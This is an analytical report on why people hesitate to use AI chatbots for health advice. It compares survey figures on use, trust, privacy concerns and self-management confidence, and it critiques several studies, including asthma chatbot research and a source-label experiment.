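# Why people hesitate to use AI chatbots for health advice

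## Health chatbots, how many people use them and how trust is measured

A health chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken questions about health, such as a rash, a blood test or a drug, in ordinary sentences and lets the person ask follow-up questions. Most now run on large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever a user writes. By 2026 about a third of adults in the United States had used a chatbot for health questions. Many others choose not to, and a good share of users have doubts about the answers.

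General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude answer questions on any subject, including health. Health-specific products are newer. Medical Economics (2026) names ChatGPT Health and Amazon Health AI, which their makers market as personal tools for interpreting lab results, explaining diagnoses and preparing for visits. Hospitals and health services also run chatbots, often inside the patient portal, the website where patients read records and book appointments. People mostly use the general-purpose kind. Among people who had recently used AI for health, Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, found that 61% had used a general chatbot and 55% an AI tool inside a web search, such as Google's summaries. In an article about a survey by the venture fund Rock Health, the trade site HIT Consultant likewise describes patients using ChatGPT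 instead of the chatbot in their hospital's portal. Early studies of acceptance mostly tested older, rule-based symptom checkers, which ask fixed questions and match the answers to a list of conditions, so applying their findings to current chatbots requires some care.

### Trust, willingness, use and reliance

Trust is the belief that a source is competent, honest and safe enough to depend on. Willingness to use is a person's stated readiness to consult a chatbot. Use means consulting one, and reliance means acting on the advice, for example by treating oneself or not seeing a doctor. News stories about polls often confuse these measures.

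Use, reliance, trust and willingness can differ in the same person. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) describes Rakesia Wilson, a 39-year-old assistant principal in Alabama who regularly asks ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot whether an ailment calls for time off to see a doctor or whether she can just keep an eye on it. Asking counts as use, and she also relies on the answer if it persuades her to stay at work and skip the appointment. Even then, she may not fully trust it, because she sometimes works 70 hours a week and could act on advice she only half believes for lack of time. She also used AI to understand her lab results after seeing an endocrinologist, which she could do without relying on it much because a specialist already had her case. Before she first tried a chatbot, she might have told a pollster that she was unwilling to use one.

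Polls measure use fairly well, because people can usually remember whether they asked a chatbot for health advice. Experiments mostly measure willingness. In a vignette experiment, researchers give people randomly varied versions of a short scenario and compare their answers, which shows what people think they would do. Reliance, meaning whether people act on the advice, is the hardest to observe, and it can help or harm a patient. Patients would therefore benefit from calibrated trust, which is high where the advice is reliable and low where it is not, rather than from more trust in general. Opinion polls do not measure how reliable the advice is, so they cannot show on their own whether trust is calibrated.

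### The main surveys

KFF (2026), an American nonprofit that researches health policy, polled adults in late winter about their use of AI for health over the past year. In May, KFF (2026) asked a new sample how often they use it. Gallup and the nonprofit West Health ran the largest poll covered here, and West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports the results. At the Pew Research Center, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) asked about reasons for use in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, ran an initial poll in the autumn of 2025, which Burke-Garcia (2025) described in *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information*. In Britain, the polling firm Focaldata did the fieldwork for King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026).

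| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | What counted as use | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burke-Garcia (NORC) | 9–13 October 2025 | 1,096 US adults, random, ±4.1 points | Used AI at least once for health information | 27% |
| West Health and Gallup | 27 October–22 December 2025 | 5,660 US adults, random, ±2.1 | Has used AI for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF, first poll | 24 February–2 March 2026 | 1,343 US adults, random, ±3 | Used AI for physical or mental health in the past year | 32% |
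| King's College London | 24–30 March 2026 | 2,093 UK adults, online panel | Used a chatbot instead of a GP or other NHS service | 15% |
| KFF, second poll | 7–31 May 2026 | 2,480 US adults, random, ±3 | Uses AI for health at least monthly | 29% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues (Pew) | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 US adults, random, ±1.8 | Ever uses a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

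Differences in the time period covered explain surprisingly little of the spread between the polls. West Health's figure has no time limit, so it should be higher than KFF's figure for a single year, but it is 25% and KFF's is 32%. Chance does not explain this 7-point gap, because the margin of error on the difference between two polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, here √(2.1² + 3²), or about 3.7 points. Some of the gap may be due to growth in the months between the polls. Some may be due to wording, since KFF has separate figures for physical health (29%) and mental health (16%), so its respondents apparently had two prompts to help them remember. The same calculation for NORC and KFF gives a margin of about 5 points, which is also the gap between them, so those two figures are hard to tell apart.

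KFF's two polls seem inconsistent. One found that 32% had used AI for health within a year, and the other that 29% use it every month, which would mean that nearly everyone who has tried it uses it regularly. That seems unlikely, since 21% of adults in Verasight's June 2025 poll, *Nearly half of Americans didn't use any AI health tools*, had asked just once or twice in a year. People probably overstate their use more when asked how often they use AI than when asked whether they have used it.

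Listing examples also raises the count of people who use chatbots for health. Pew Research Center (2026) first asked whether people ever use a chatbot, and 51% did. Those people then answered yes or no to each of eight possible health reasons. In total, 34% of adults chose at least one reason. The most common was getting information quickly (28%), while 25% of adults chose working out the cause of symptoms and 15% chose deciding whether to go to a doctor. When Pew asked in October 2025 how often people get health information from chatbots, only about 2 in 10 answered "at least sometimes", as Swenson and Sanders report. Use grew in the eight months between the two surveys, but a person who once pasted in a lab result will also say yes to an item about lab results and may well not think of it as getting health information "sometimes".

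The British figure of 15% looks low beside the American ones because it counts only people who had asked a chatbot *instead of* contacting a GP or another NHS service. King's College London separately counted those who had asked a chatbot *as well as* contacting one of these services, who made up 25%. Respondents could choose both answers, so the two percentages cannot be added together. Of all these headline figures, the 15% comes closest to measuring substitution, but it does not show how many of those people would otherwise have called the GP.

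Poll results also depend on how respondents are recruited. The American polls in the table recruit at random from lists of addresses or telephone numbers, so nearly every adult has a known chance of selection, and they give people without internet access another way to answer. An ordinary online panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, and the pollster weights their answers to match the population on traits such as age, sex and region. These people are probably more comfortable online than the general population, and weighting cannot fully correct for that. It is hard to say how much this inflates estimates of chatbot use. Verasight, with 490 respondents, got 52% for the past year, far above KFF's later 32%. But Rock Health, whose 8,000 respondents matched the census profile, also got 32% in December 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information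 up 16% from 2024*.

The definition of "use" is also unclear. Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, and 68% of adults in KFF's first poll had looked for health information through a search engine in the past year. Some of them read an AI summary without seeking one, and whether they count as users depends on whether they noticed that it came from AI.

### How much people trust the answers

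KFF asked how much people trust AI tools to provide reliable health information. Of those who had used AI for physical health in the past year, 69% trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount", compared with 18% of those who had not. Weighting the two groups by size gives roughly one in three among all adults.

The share of users who trusted AI's health answers was half as large in Gallup's poll as in KFF's, though Gallup polled the same country only a few months earlier. Among people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, Gallup found that 33% trusted the accuracy of the information, 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither. Only 4% trusted it strongly. The answer scales probably account for much of the gap between the polls. Gallup offered a neutral option, whereas KFF respondents with mild and mixed feelings could choose "a fair amount". The 4% figure is often quoted alone, which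 makes users look more suspicious than they are because it leaves out people who trusted the information less strongly.

Pollsters also ask people to compare a chatbot with a doctor. In NORC's 2025 poll, 6% of adults trusted AI more than their own provider and another 15% trusted it equally. King's College London asked people whether they would trust a doctor or an AI system more to get the right outcome in several clinical tasks. For psychological therapy, 78% chose the doctor and 5% the AI system. These comparisons don't measure how much people trust a chatbot, since someone can think quite well of it and still trust a doctor more.

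Satisfaction is different from trust, though reports often treat them as the same. In KFF's first poll, 92% of those who had used AI for physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the replies, but only 19% were very satisfied. Pew's users split almost evenly between finding the information extremely or very helpful (47%) and somewhat helpful (48%). An answer can help someone frame a question for their doctor even if they don't believe all of it. In May, KFF found that 56% of adults feel confident they can tell true from false health information from a chatbot, but this measures confidence in their own judgement rather than trust in the chatbot.

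The surveys have less data on reliance. West Health reports that 14% of recent users skipped a visit to a provider in the past 30 days because of what AI told them, while 84% still saw one. In Britain, 21% of those who had used a chatbot for health had at some time decided not to seek professional advice because of something it said. West Health also projects its 14% to 14 million American adults, which is inconsistent with the same survey's estimate that about 66 million have ever used AI for health, since 14% of 66 million is just over 9 million. The percentage is safer to use, but it does not show whether the skipped visits were needed.

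### Rising use, low trust

Surveys consistently show that use is growing. In KFF's polling, the share of American adults who use AI for health at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026. Rock Health's figure doubled from 16% in 2024 to 32% in 2025, though Rock Health invests in digital health and so has some interest in reporting growth. NORC's follow-up, *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, found the largest increases among adults aged 45 and over and among first-time users.

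Trust does not seem to have risen with use. In a survey that SSRS ran for the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center, 42% of adults were open to AI as part of their care in January 2026, down from 52% in 2024. In the same June survey in which a third of Americans reported using chatbots for health, 60% were uncomfortable with AI for healthcare tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*). Both questions are about AI in a patient's medical care, though, not a program a person chooses to open at home. The evidence that trust has stayed low is also weaker than the evidence that use has risen, because it comes mostly from questions asked only once, while the evidence on use comes from repeated questions.

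The people who use health chatbots and the people who doubt them are often different people. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60% of Americans who feel more excited than concerned about the spread of AI use chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who feel more concerned. KFF's gap between 69% and 18% is consistent with this. A single poll cannot show whether trust leads people to try a chatbot or trying one builds trust, though presumably both happen.

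A fifth of worried people still ask AI about their health, and a third of Gallup's recent users distrust what they read. The most likely explanation is that asking commits them to very little. Low trust may limit what people do with an answer more than whether they ask. In West Health's survey, 71% of recent users wanted a quick answer, 67% were curious what AI would say, and 59% were doing their own research before seeing a doctor. People who will soon see a doctor can tolerate a mediocre answer. In a YouGov survey, only 11% of Millennials and 5% of Baby Boomers and older people named AI as their first source of health information.

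### Three questions behind the decision

People may choose not to ask a chatbot about their health because they don't need advice, don't trust the chatbot to give it, or would rather see a person. The polls above mostly measure whether people used a chatbot, rather than their reasons. The 68% of Americans who had not used AI for health in KFF's first poll include people who were well all year, people who think chatbots make things up, and people who called their doctor instead.

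Whether someone needs advice depends partly on self-management confidence, the belief that one can handle a health condition day to day without further help. A person who has lived with asthma for thirty years may have nothing to ask. But people are often unsure whether they need advice. In the King's College London survey, 39% of those who had used a chatbot for health said one reason was that they were unsure whether the problem was serious enough for a GP.

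Distrust of chatbots and the wish for a human being are easy to confuse, because both lead patients to see a doctor. Tamara Ruppart, a 47-year-old director in Los Angeles, gave Swenson and Sanders reasons of both kinds. She distrusts chatbots, which she considers too risky given her family history of breast cancer. She can also contact doctors in her husband's family, so she would have someone else to ask even if the chatbot were excellent. Trust in doctors also depends on their circumstances. When King's College London asked who would better predict which patients are at risk of a stroke, 58% put more trust in "a doctor", but only 45% did when the doctor was at the end of a long and busy shift.

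Perceived severity and access to care can change the answer to any of the three questions. Perceived severity is how serious a person believes a symptom or illness to be, which may differ from how serious it is. Access to care is whether a person can see a clinician reasonably soon and at a price they can afford. A quarter of the British users turned to a chatbot because they were waiting too long for the NHS. Attempts to make chatbots more acceptable also address different questions. Disclosing sources and limits is meant to earn trust. In a hybrid pathway, a chatbot does part of the work and a clinician reviews it, takes over or stays responsible. This is meant for people who want a human involved, and it may do little for someone who never felt a need to ask.

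## Confidence in managing one's own condition

Some people decline to use a chatbot because they feel they can already manage their illness. The most direct evidence comes from adults with asthma, which patients mostly manage themselves by using inhalers and avoiding triggers.

*AI-Enhanced Conversational Agents for Personalized Asthma Support in People With Asthma* (Moradbakhti, 2026) reports a survey of 1,257 UK adults from YouGov's online panel who said they had asthma. The survey had 38 closed and 12 open questions about their illness, care, use of technology and an imagined chatbot, AsthmaBot, which would work through a messaging service such as WhatsApp. Of the respondents, 17% were very interested in using it and 36% were somewhat interested, or 53% in total. The other 47% included people who answered "neutral", so not all of them were turning it down. Respondents had no chatbot to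 try, so the survey measured only their willingness to use one.

The answers are also older than the publication date suggests. *Assessing the Feasibility of a Text-Based Conversational Agent for Asthma Support* (Calvo, Peters and colleagues, 2023), the same team's plan for a later trial, already gives the sample size and the 53%. The team submitted that plan in September 2022, and the journal accepted it in January 2023. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so most respondents had probably never used anything like it. Nine in ten had used a virtual assistant, and they may have pictured one when they answered.

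### Who wanted the asthma chatbot

Moradbakhti's team sorted the written reasons for not wanting AsthmaBot into four themes: doubt that the technology works, doubt that it could give personal rather than generic advice, asthma too mild to need it, and worry about hacking and privacy. The paper does not report how many people gave each reason. Neither self-management confidence nor the wish for a human has its own theme, and the team filed "I would rather talk to my doctor or asthma nurse" under doubts about technology. The theme closest to self-management confidence is mild asthma, but the respondent who would find a chatbot more useful "if my asthma was worse than it is" was talking about need rather than skill in managing the condition.

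In the closed questions, 89.9% of the uninterested said they would prefer to talk to a human about their asthma, compared with 81.7% of the interested. Because a large majority of both groups shared this preference, it cannot explain much about who declines. Confidence explains slightly more, as 59.1% of the uninterested were very confident about managing their asthma, compared with 44.7% of the interested.

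The share of confident people who were interested is more useful, and it can be calculated from the paper's figures. For the very confident, it is (0.53 × 0.447) / (0.53 × 0.447 + 0.47 × 0.591), or about 46%. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Respondent's own rating | Share of sample | Interested in AsthmaBot |
|---|---|---|
| Very confident managing asthma | 51.5% | 46% |
| Somewhat confident | 45.6% | 61% |
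| Not confident | 2.9% | 54% |
| Asthma not serious | 62.7% | 49% |
| Somewhat serious | 31.1% | 61% |
| Very serious | 6.2% | 59% |
| Confident using technology | 95% | 54% |
| Not confident using technology | 5% | 31% |

The gap between the very confident and the somewhat confident is 15 points, which is unlikely to be chance but is not large. The effect size φ, the square root of chi-squared divided by the sample size, is √(26.84/1257), or about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Almost half of the very confident still wanted the chatbot. Only about 36 people said they were not confident, so their 54% has a margin of error of about 16 points. The survey therefore compares people who feel very able to manage their condition with people who feel fairly able, and it provides little evidence about those who feel they cannot cope.

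Perceived seriousness shows a similar pattern. People who rated their asthma "not serious" differed from those who gave any higher rating, but the higher ratings differed little from one another. People who rated their asthma as more serious also reported more disturbed sleep, more limits on their activities and more emergency visits, so the ratings partly reflect symptoms.

About a third (32%) of the uninterested respondents were still interested in a feature that would judge the severity of their asthma from a voice recording. The question described the feature in flattering terms, referring to signals "that only a computer can detect". But it makes sense that someone who doesn't want advice might want a measurement they can't make at home.

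These findings come from a cross-sectional survey, in which each person answered only once, so they cannot show that confidence *causes* people to lose interest in a chatbot. Mild asthma or a good asthma nurse could produce both the confidence and the lack of interest. The team tested each factor separately and did not check whether confidence still mattered among people who rated their asthma equally serious. If people with mild asthma tend to be more confident, as seems likely, that check would probably shrink the 15-point gap. Comparing people with equal trust in the health system might instead widen the gap a little, because confident respondents trusted the system slightly more, and people who trusted it were more interested in the chatbot.

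### Self-efficacy and its two predictions

Self-efficacy, a term the psychologist Albert Bandura introduced in 1977, is the belief that one can do what a situation requires. Self-management confidence is self-efficacy about an illness. It could make people either less or more likely to use chatbots. People who feel on top of their condition should have fewer questions to ask. But people who believe in their own ability also tend to look things up, compare the results with what the doctor said and make up their own minds, and a chatbot is convenient for that.

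The asthma results fit the idea that confident people ask less. The best-known figures supporting the idea that they research more are Gallup's. In the latest round shown in West Health-Gallup's *Reasons for using AI for health-related information (last 30 days)*, 62% of recent users said they had turned to AI because they prefer to research on their own before seeing a doctor, and 58% because they prefer to do so afterwards. At least a fifth of users gave both reasons, since the two figures add up to 120%. Those who research after an appointment already have a professional's answer, so they are supplementing the visit rather than replacing it.

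These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Everyone who answered had used AI for health, so the sample leaves out confident people who felt no need to ask. West Health-Gallup also asked about a preference for research rather than about confidence, and a nervous patient who left the appointment without understanding the diagnosis might choose the same answer. The 73% who wanted additional information could include both confident and nervous people. The poll does establish that doing one's own research is a common motive for using AI.

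Both predictions could be true if they apply at different times. Someone with stable asthma might ask nothing for a year, then get a new inhaler and ask ChatGPT several questions about it. Confident people would have questions less often but be more willing to look for answers on their own when they do. No survey in this report follows the same people long enough to test this.

People who research their own health may also be harder to convince. Alzghaibi, Mughal and colleagues (2026) call this the "empowered patient paradox" in *Digital health information-seeking behaviors and trust in AI-based physician chatbots*. They surveyed 322 adults with high blood pressure in Saudi Arabia, recruited through patient groups on WhatsApp, Telegram and Facebook, about the physician chatbot in Sehhaty, the health ministry's app. About 60% agreed that they search online to decide whether they need a doctor,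 and 52% agreed that they search after an appointment to compare what they find with the doctor's diagnosis.

The paper's discussion of the paradox seems inconsistent with its results. In the statistical model, more online searching is associated with a higher score for "chatbot safety and trust" (β = 0.19, meaning that a one-standard-deviation rise in searching goes with a 0.19-standard-deviation rise in the score), but the discussion describes the association as negative.

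The wording of the questionnaire probably explains this. The team dropped the item that expressed trust most plainly, that the chatbot is safe enough to rely on for a diagnosis. The three items it kept were that the chatbot is not safe compared with a human doctor, that it lacks a doctor's power to decide about the patient's condition, and that the patient still has to talk to a doctor. Unless the team reversed the scoring, which the paper does not mention, a patient with many doubts gets a high "trust" score. Read that way, the results support the conclusion of Alzghaibi and colleagues that people who search more doubt the chatbot more, but the effect is modest and was measured with three awkwardly worded items.

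The Saudi survey also did not measure how confident patients felt about managing their blood pressure. Its closest measure was how reliable they found the ministry's self-assessment tool. So the paradox, if real, is about people who check things, including their doctors' diagnoses. They may well check a chatbot's answers too, which might make them fairly safe users.

### Three kinds of confidence

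Surveys use "confidence" for at least three different beliefs: that one can manage the illness, use the technology, and tell whether an answer is true. A retired nurse with diabetes may be confident that she can manage her condition and spot a wrong insulin dose, but not that she can use a chatbot.

In the asthma survey, people who were very confident in managing their asthma were less interested in AsthmaBot than those who were somewhat confident, but people who were confident with technology were more interested than those who were not (54% against 31%). The 31% is a rough estimate because only about 60 respondents lacked confidence with technology, as one would expect of an online panel. Questions about ease of use are common in research on who adopts AI. In *Predicting the Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence for Health Information*, for instance, respondents rated the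 statement "Learning to use generative AI for health information–seeking seems easy for me", which a person could strongly agree with without knowing how to manage an asthma attack.

In KFF's 2024 poll, 9% of American adults were very confident that they could tell true from false information from an AI chatbot, 33% were somewhat confident, and 56% were not confident. People who had used AI were more confident than those who had not (49% against 32%), but half of users still lacked confidence, as did seven in ten adults aged 65 and over. Only 36% of all adults were confident that chatbots' health information is accurate.

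By May 2026, the share of people who felt able to tell true from false had reached 56%, whereas two years earlier 56% did not feel able to. An increase is plausible after two years of practice, but its size is uncertain because the 2024 question was about chatbot information in general and the 2026 question was about health. Neither poll tested whether people could actually tell the difference, and someone who wrongly believes they can spot errors may act on a bad answer that a less confident person would have checked with a pharmacist.

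A finding that "confident patients" want or don't want chatbots therefore means little unless it is clear what they are confident about. A questionnaire that combined the three kinds of confidence into one score could easily show no effect, because the effects of confidence with the illness and confidence with the technology would cancel out.

### People with long-term conditions in 2023 and since

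Wu, Summers and colleagues (2024) surveyed 888 people for *AI Hesitancy and Acceptability* between January and March 2023, in the first months of ChatGPT. They advertised the survey on the Facebook page of diabetes.co.uk, a large online community, because its members were known for using technology to manage their own conditions. Almost half of the respondents had type 2 diabetes, and the median age was 63. If self-management makes people keen on chatbots, this group should have been keen on them.

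Only 30.1% of respondents said they were likely to use a health chatbot in the next 12 months if one were available. When asked whether chatbots can give accurate medical advice, 58.5% were unsure, 30.1% said no and 11.4% said yes. Two-thirds were at most slightly familiar with AI chatbots, and the questionnaire gave Alexa and Siri as examples, so many of the doubts may have been about voice assistants.

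The 30% is well below the 53% in the asthma survey, but the questions differ. People can more easily say they are "somewhat interested" in a free asthma service than predict that they will use a chatbot within a year. The same respondents were much more willing to try a specific chatbot. Of those who answered, 65% said they would try the voice-based one that the research team was developing. That question had no "unsure" option, and 328 people skipped it, so the 65% is probably too high.

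Wu and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how strongly each factor predicted willingness, holding the others constant. The strongest predictors were trust in a chatbot's advice (β = 0.26) and comfort with describing symptoms to one (0.23), followed by how often people looked up health information online (0.20) and familiarity with AI chatbots (0.17). Age and worry about privacy made no clear difference. The model explained 39% of the variation in willingness. Some of that is close to circular, since being comfortable describing symptoms to a health chatbot is nearly the same as being willing to use one.

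Frequent searchers were more willing to use a chatbot in the British survey but apparently more doubtful about one in the Saudi survey. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since someone who regularly checks several sources can add a chatbot without having a high opinion of it.

In the diabetes community, 81% wanted a real person for talking about general health and 57% for nutrition. For collecting their symptoms, 46% wanted a person and 44% did not mind whether a person or a bot did it. As with the voice feature in the asthma survey, these patients were more comfortable with a machine that gathers information than one that gives advice. Experienced patients may feel they already have enough advice, but the survey did not measure confidence in self-management, so it cannot confirm this.

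Later surveys have found much higher use, but they mostly cover the general public rather than people with long-term conditions. In KFF's first 2026 poll, 32% of American adults had used AI for health, whereas the 30% in the diabetes community only thought they might. *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT* found that 66.3% of 735 adults in western Saudi Arabia had used ChatGPT for health, although an online questionnaire about ChatGPT probably attracted people who use it. Doubts about acting on the answers have persisted. In another Saudi survey, *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, people rated their understanding of AI recommendations above the midpoint of the scale and their confidence in acting on them below it.

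### When confidence is a good reason to decline

It is reasonable for people to decline a chatbot because they believe they can manage their own condition, if they are right and the chatbot would add little. For example, a person with asthma loses almost nothing by not asking a chatbot if the asthma rarely bothers them, they use their inhaler correctly, they know what to do in an attack, and they see a nurse every year.

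There is also little proof so far that asthma chatbots improve people's health. *Conversational Agents for Asthma and Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease Management*, a review of research up to February 2025, found 15 studies, only 4 of which measured direct clinical outcomes. In a trial reported in *A text-based conversational agent for asthma support* (2024), Cook, Peters and colleagues, the team behind the asthma survey, gave 150 adults access to a chatbot named Brisa for 28 days in 2023. Brisa assessed their risk of an attack and gave advice that doctors had checked. Three-quarters used it at least once, and those who did had an average of 2.4 conversations. Of the 69 people who rated it in the exit survey, 57% said it made them feel confident in managing their asthma and 48% said they had learned something new.

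Asthma control scores in the trial improved by 8%, but there was no comparison group, so they may have improved anyway. Cook and colleagues seem to be mistaken in calling the change clinically significant. The total score for the questionnaire's five items improved by 1.18 points, or about 0.24 points per item, while the usual threshold for a change that matters to patients is an average of 0.5 points per item. A patient who felt confident managing their asthma and declined to use Brisa would probably have missed little benefit.

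Many people with asthma misjudge how well it is controlled. *A multinational observational study identifying primary care patients at risk of overestimation* covered 4,274 adults on combination inhalers between 2011 and 2014, 60% of them in the UK. It compared their views of their asthma control over the previous four weeks with the Global Initiative for Asthma criteria, which cover daytime symptoms, night waking, reliever inhaler use and limits on activity. Of the 2,582 who believed their asthma was well controlled, 71% did not meet the criteria for control. Among those who thought their asthma was *not* well controlled, 33% met them.

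Of the patients who called their asthma well controlled, 29% met the criteria for full control, compared with 33% of those who said it was not well controlled. Patients' own ratings therefore did not help distinguish full control from anything less. But the criteria are strict, and many patients who did not meet them had partly controlled asthma, so the ratings may have been better at identifying the worst cases. All the patients also had prescriptions for fairly strong treatment, and people with milder asthma might judge their own control more accurately.

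*Burden and unmet needs in asthma care in the Asia‐Pacific region* describes a survey of 8,000 patients in 11 European countries in which 80% of those with uncontrolled asthma considered it well controlled, and over two-thirds did not consider it serious. Some of the 63% of respondents in the asthma chatbot survey who called their asthma "not serious" may therefore have been mistaken. People also lose track of their medicine use. According to *Expert Consensus on SABA Use for Asthma Clinical Decision-Making*, the records of 720 Australian patients suggested that more than half might be overusing their reliever inhalers, but only 28% reported doing so.

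Believing that one's asthma is under control differs from feeling able to manage it. Someone can know exactly what to do in an attack and still have too many attacks. Moradbakhti's team asked about symptoms but reported how they relate to perceived seriousness, not to confidence, so readers cannot tell how many of the confident people who declined AsthmaBot were right to be confident.

A person's access to other support matters as much as whether their confidence is justified. Of those uninterested in AsthmaBot, 75% had support from a GP, so most of them still had care after turning down the chatbot. The other 25%, about 12% of the whole sample, had no GP support for their asthma and did not want a chatbot either. Some of them surely have asthma so mild that they need neither, but misplaced confidence is most dangerous in this group because nobody else is likely to notice it.

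A chatbot that only answers questions will do little for people who are wrongly confident that they are managing their condition well, since they have no questions to ask. Asking them a few specific questions would help more, such as how often they woke up wheezing in the past month or how many reliever inhalers they have finished this year. These questions can come just as well from a nurse, a pharmacist or a paper questionnaire as from a chatbot.

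## Distrust of the advice

Someone with a health question may avoid asking a chatbot because they wouldn't believe the answer. Distrust of a chatbot can involve at least four doubts: that the answer will be right, that the chatbot knows enough about the person, that the company behind it will handle what they type properly, and that anyone will be responsible if the advice does harm. A person can have one of these doubts without the others. For instance, a more accurate model won't reassure someone who is worried about where their blood test results will end up.

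Researchers often divide trust more simply. *Can users trust AI doctors?* separates a chatbot's perceived ability from its perceived honesty, which covers whether it seems truthful and seems to consider the user's interests. Neither category covers whether the user would have anyone to complain to.

### Wrong answers

Many people worry about wrong answers. When King's College London asked British adults which feeling came closest to their own about the NHS using AI for tasks such as diagnosis, 39% chose anxiety about whether it is safe and accurate, 24% chose concern that healthcare would feel less human, and 28% chose one of two positive feelings. None of the options covered privacy or responsibility, so the results don't show whether people worry more about accuracy than about those. The question was also about AI that NHS staff use, and people may feel differently about a chatbot at home.

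People can doubt a chatbot's accuracy without believing that it misleads people. *Comparing Perceptions of ChatGPT Use in Health Attitude Contexts* (Al Suwaidan, Althumairi and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 194 people in Saudi Arabia who used ChatGPT and 61 who knew of it but did not use it, conducted between November 2023 and February 2024. Only 25% of the users agreed that they appreciated the accuracy and reliability of its health information, and 45% disagreed. But only 35% agreed that ChatGPT leads to misleading information, while 44% were neutral. Many users apparently didn't know how good the answers were, which is reasonable for someone who cannot check them.

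### Answers that ignore the person

People may distrust a chatbot's health advice because they believe a machine will overlook their particular circumstances, a belief psychologists call "uniqueness neglect." Such circumstances can make usually sound advice wrong for the person asking. Ibuprofen, for example, is a sensible suggestion for a sore back, but a poor one for someone with kidney disease. One written reason for declining the asthma chatbot was a similar doubt, that its advice would be generic.

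The largest survey of patients gives little sign that the worry that AI doesn't know them personally is separate from a general distrust of it. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports questionnaires from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries, collected between February and November 2023. About 44% trusted AI "much" or "very much" to give reliable information about their health, and the same share trusted it about their diagnosis. The share was 42% for their response to treatment, which varies a good deal from one patient to the next. If patients mainly thought that AI knew medicine but didn't know them, trust should probably have fallen further on that question. But all three questions were about the patient's own health, so the survey can't show whether patients trust AI more with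 general medical questions.

People who want more personal advice from a chatbot have to give up some privacy. Someone with kidney disease, for example, has to give a company part of their medical history.

### What companies do with health data

According to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 77% of American adults are concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools. Yet 41% of those who use AI for health, or 13% of all adults, have uploaded their own medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes. Among those who did, 65% are also concerned about privacy.

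Privacy worries may affect what people do, since people without them were nearly twice as likely to have uploaded something. Combining the figures gives upload rates of about 11% for the worried, (0.13 × 0.65) / 0.77, and about 20% for everyone else, (0.13 × 0.35) / 0.23. These estimates are rough because only about 175 people in the sample had uploaded anything. Worried people may also use AI less for other reasons, which could account for the difference.

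People who worry about leaks but upload their health information anyway aren't necessarily careless. Someone who opens a puzzling lab result on a Friday evening can get an explanation within seconds, while the harm from a leak may never come.

Kikuchi and colleagues asked people who use chatbots for health how comfortable they would be sharing personal health information with one. Of these users, 29% would be extremely or very comfortable, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable. This is compatible with KFF's finding that 65% of uploaders were concerned, because the two polls asked different groups and a person can be both somewhat comfortable and somewhat concerned. How cautious the public looks probably depends a good deal on whether the question uses the word "concerned" or "comfortable".

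Making data anonymous reassures only some people. King's College London asked people how they would feel about their NHS records being used to train AI tools. Half were asked about data that could identify them, and half about data that could not. With identifiable data, 33% were comfortable and 47% uncomfortable, compared with 40% comfortable and 36% uncomfortable with anonymous data. Some of that 36% may not believe that anonymous data stays anonymous, and others may object to the use itself. The question also described tools that could benefit future patients, which probably attracts more sympathy than a technology company's product would.

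None of these questions measures what people think of a company's motives, such as whether they expect its chatbot to steer them towards something it profits from. Privacy is easier to ask about, so there are more figures on it, but it isn't necessarily the more important worry.

### Nobody to hold responsible

King's College London also asked whom people would hold most responsible if a clinician used AI to help read scans and X-rays and a problem was missed. The largest share (34%) chose the doctor or other professional using the AI, and 24% chose the NHS trust or hospital that introduced it. A fifth thought no single party would be responsible, 10% chose the regulators and 6% chose the company that developed the AI.

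In the survey, 58% of respondents blamed either the professional or the hospital, and 6% blamed the developer. When someone asks ChatGPT about a lump at home, no professional or hospital is involved. People wouldn't necessarily excuse the developer in that situation, because the survey question offered them more obvious candidates to blame. But the answers do show how much people rely on having a professional to hold responsible for mistakes. In the same survey, 76% wanted AI tools for patient care to have official approval, even if this delayed their adoption. Approval would at least give patients a regulator to complain to.

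### The same text with different labels

Unlike attitude surveys, experiments can separate distrust of AI from dislike of what it writes by giving people the same text and changing only its stated author. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) ran two such experiments in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*.

A doctor wrote four questions that a patient might type on a health website, about colonoscopy, agoraphobia, acid reflux and giving up smoking. ChatGPT 3.5 drafted the answers, and a doctor then edited them, added information and checked them. Every participant read the same questions and answers, but the researchers randomly assigned one of three labels for the source: a doctor, an AI chatbot, or an AI chatbot with a doctor's revisions. The last label was true for all the answers. Participants then rated how reliable, understandable and empathetic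 the answers were. Because the text was identical and the labels were random, any difference in average ratings beyond chance must come from the label.

The first experiment had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities. Those who were told the answers came from a doctor rated them as more reliable (d = 0.28) and more empathetic (d = 0.27) than those who were told they came from AI. These effects are small. With a d of 0.28, a random person from the doctor group would give a higher reliability rating than a random person from the AI group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. Adding a doctor to the AI label did not reduce the difference in ratings. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* found that people also trusted doctors somewhat less when they read that the doctors used AI.

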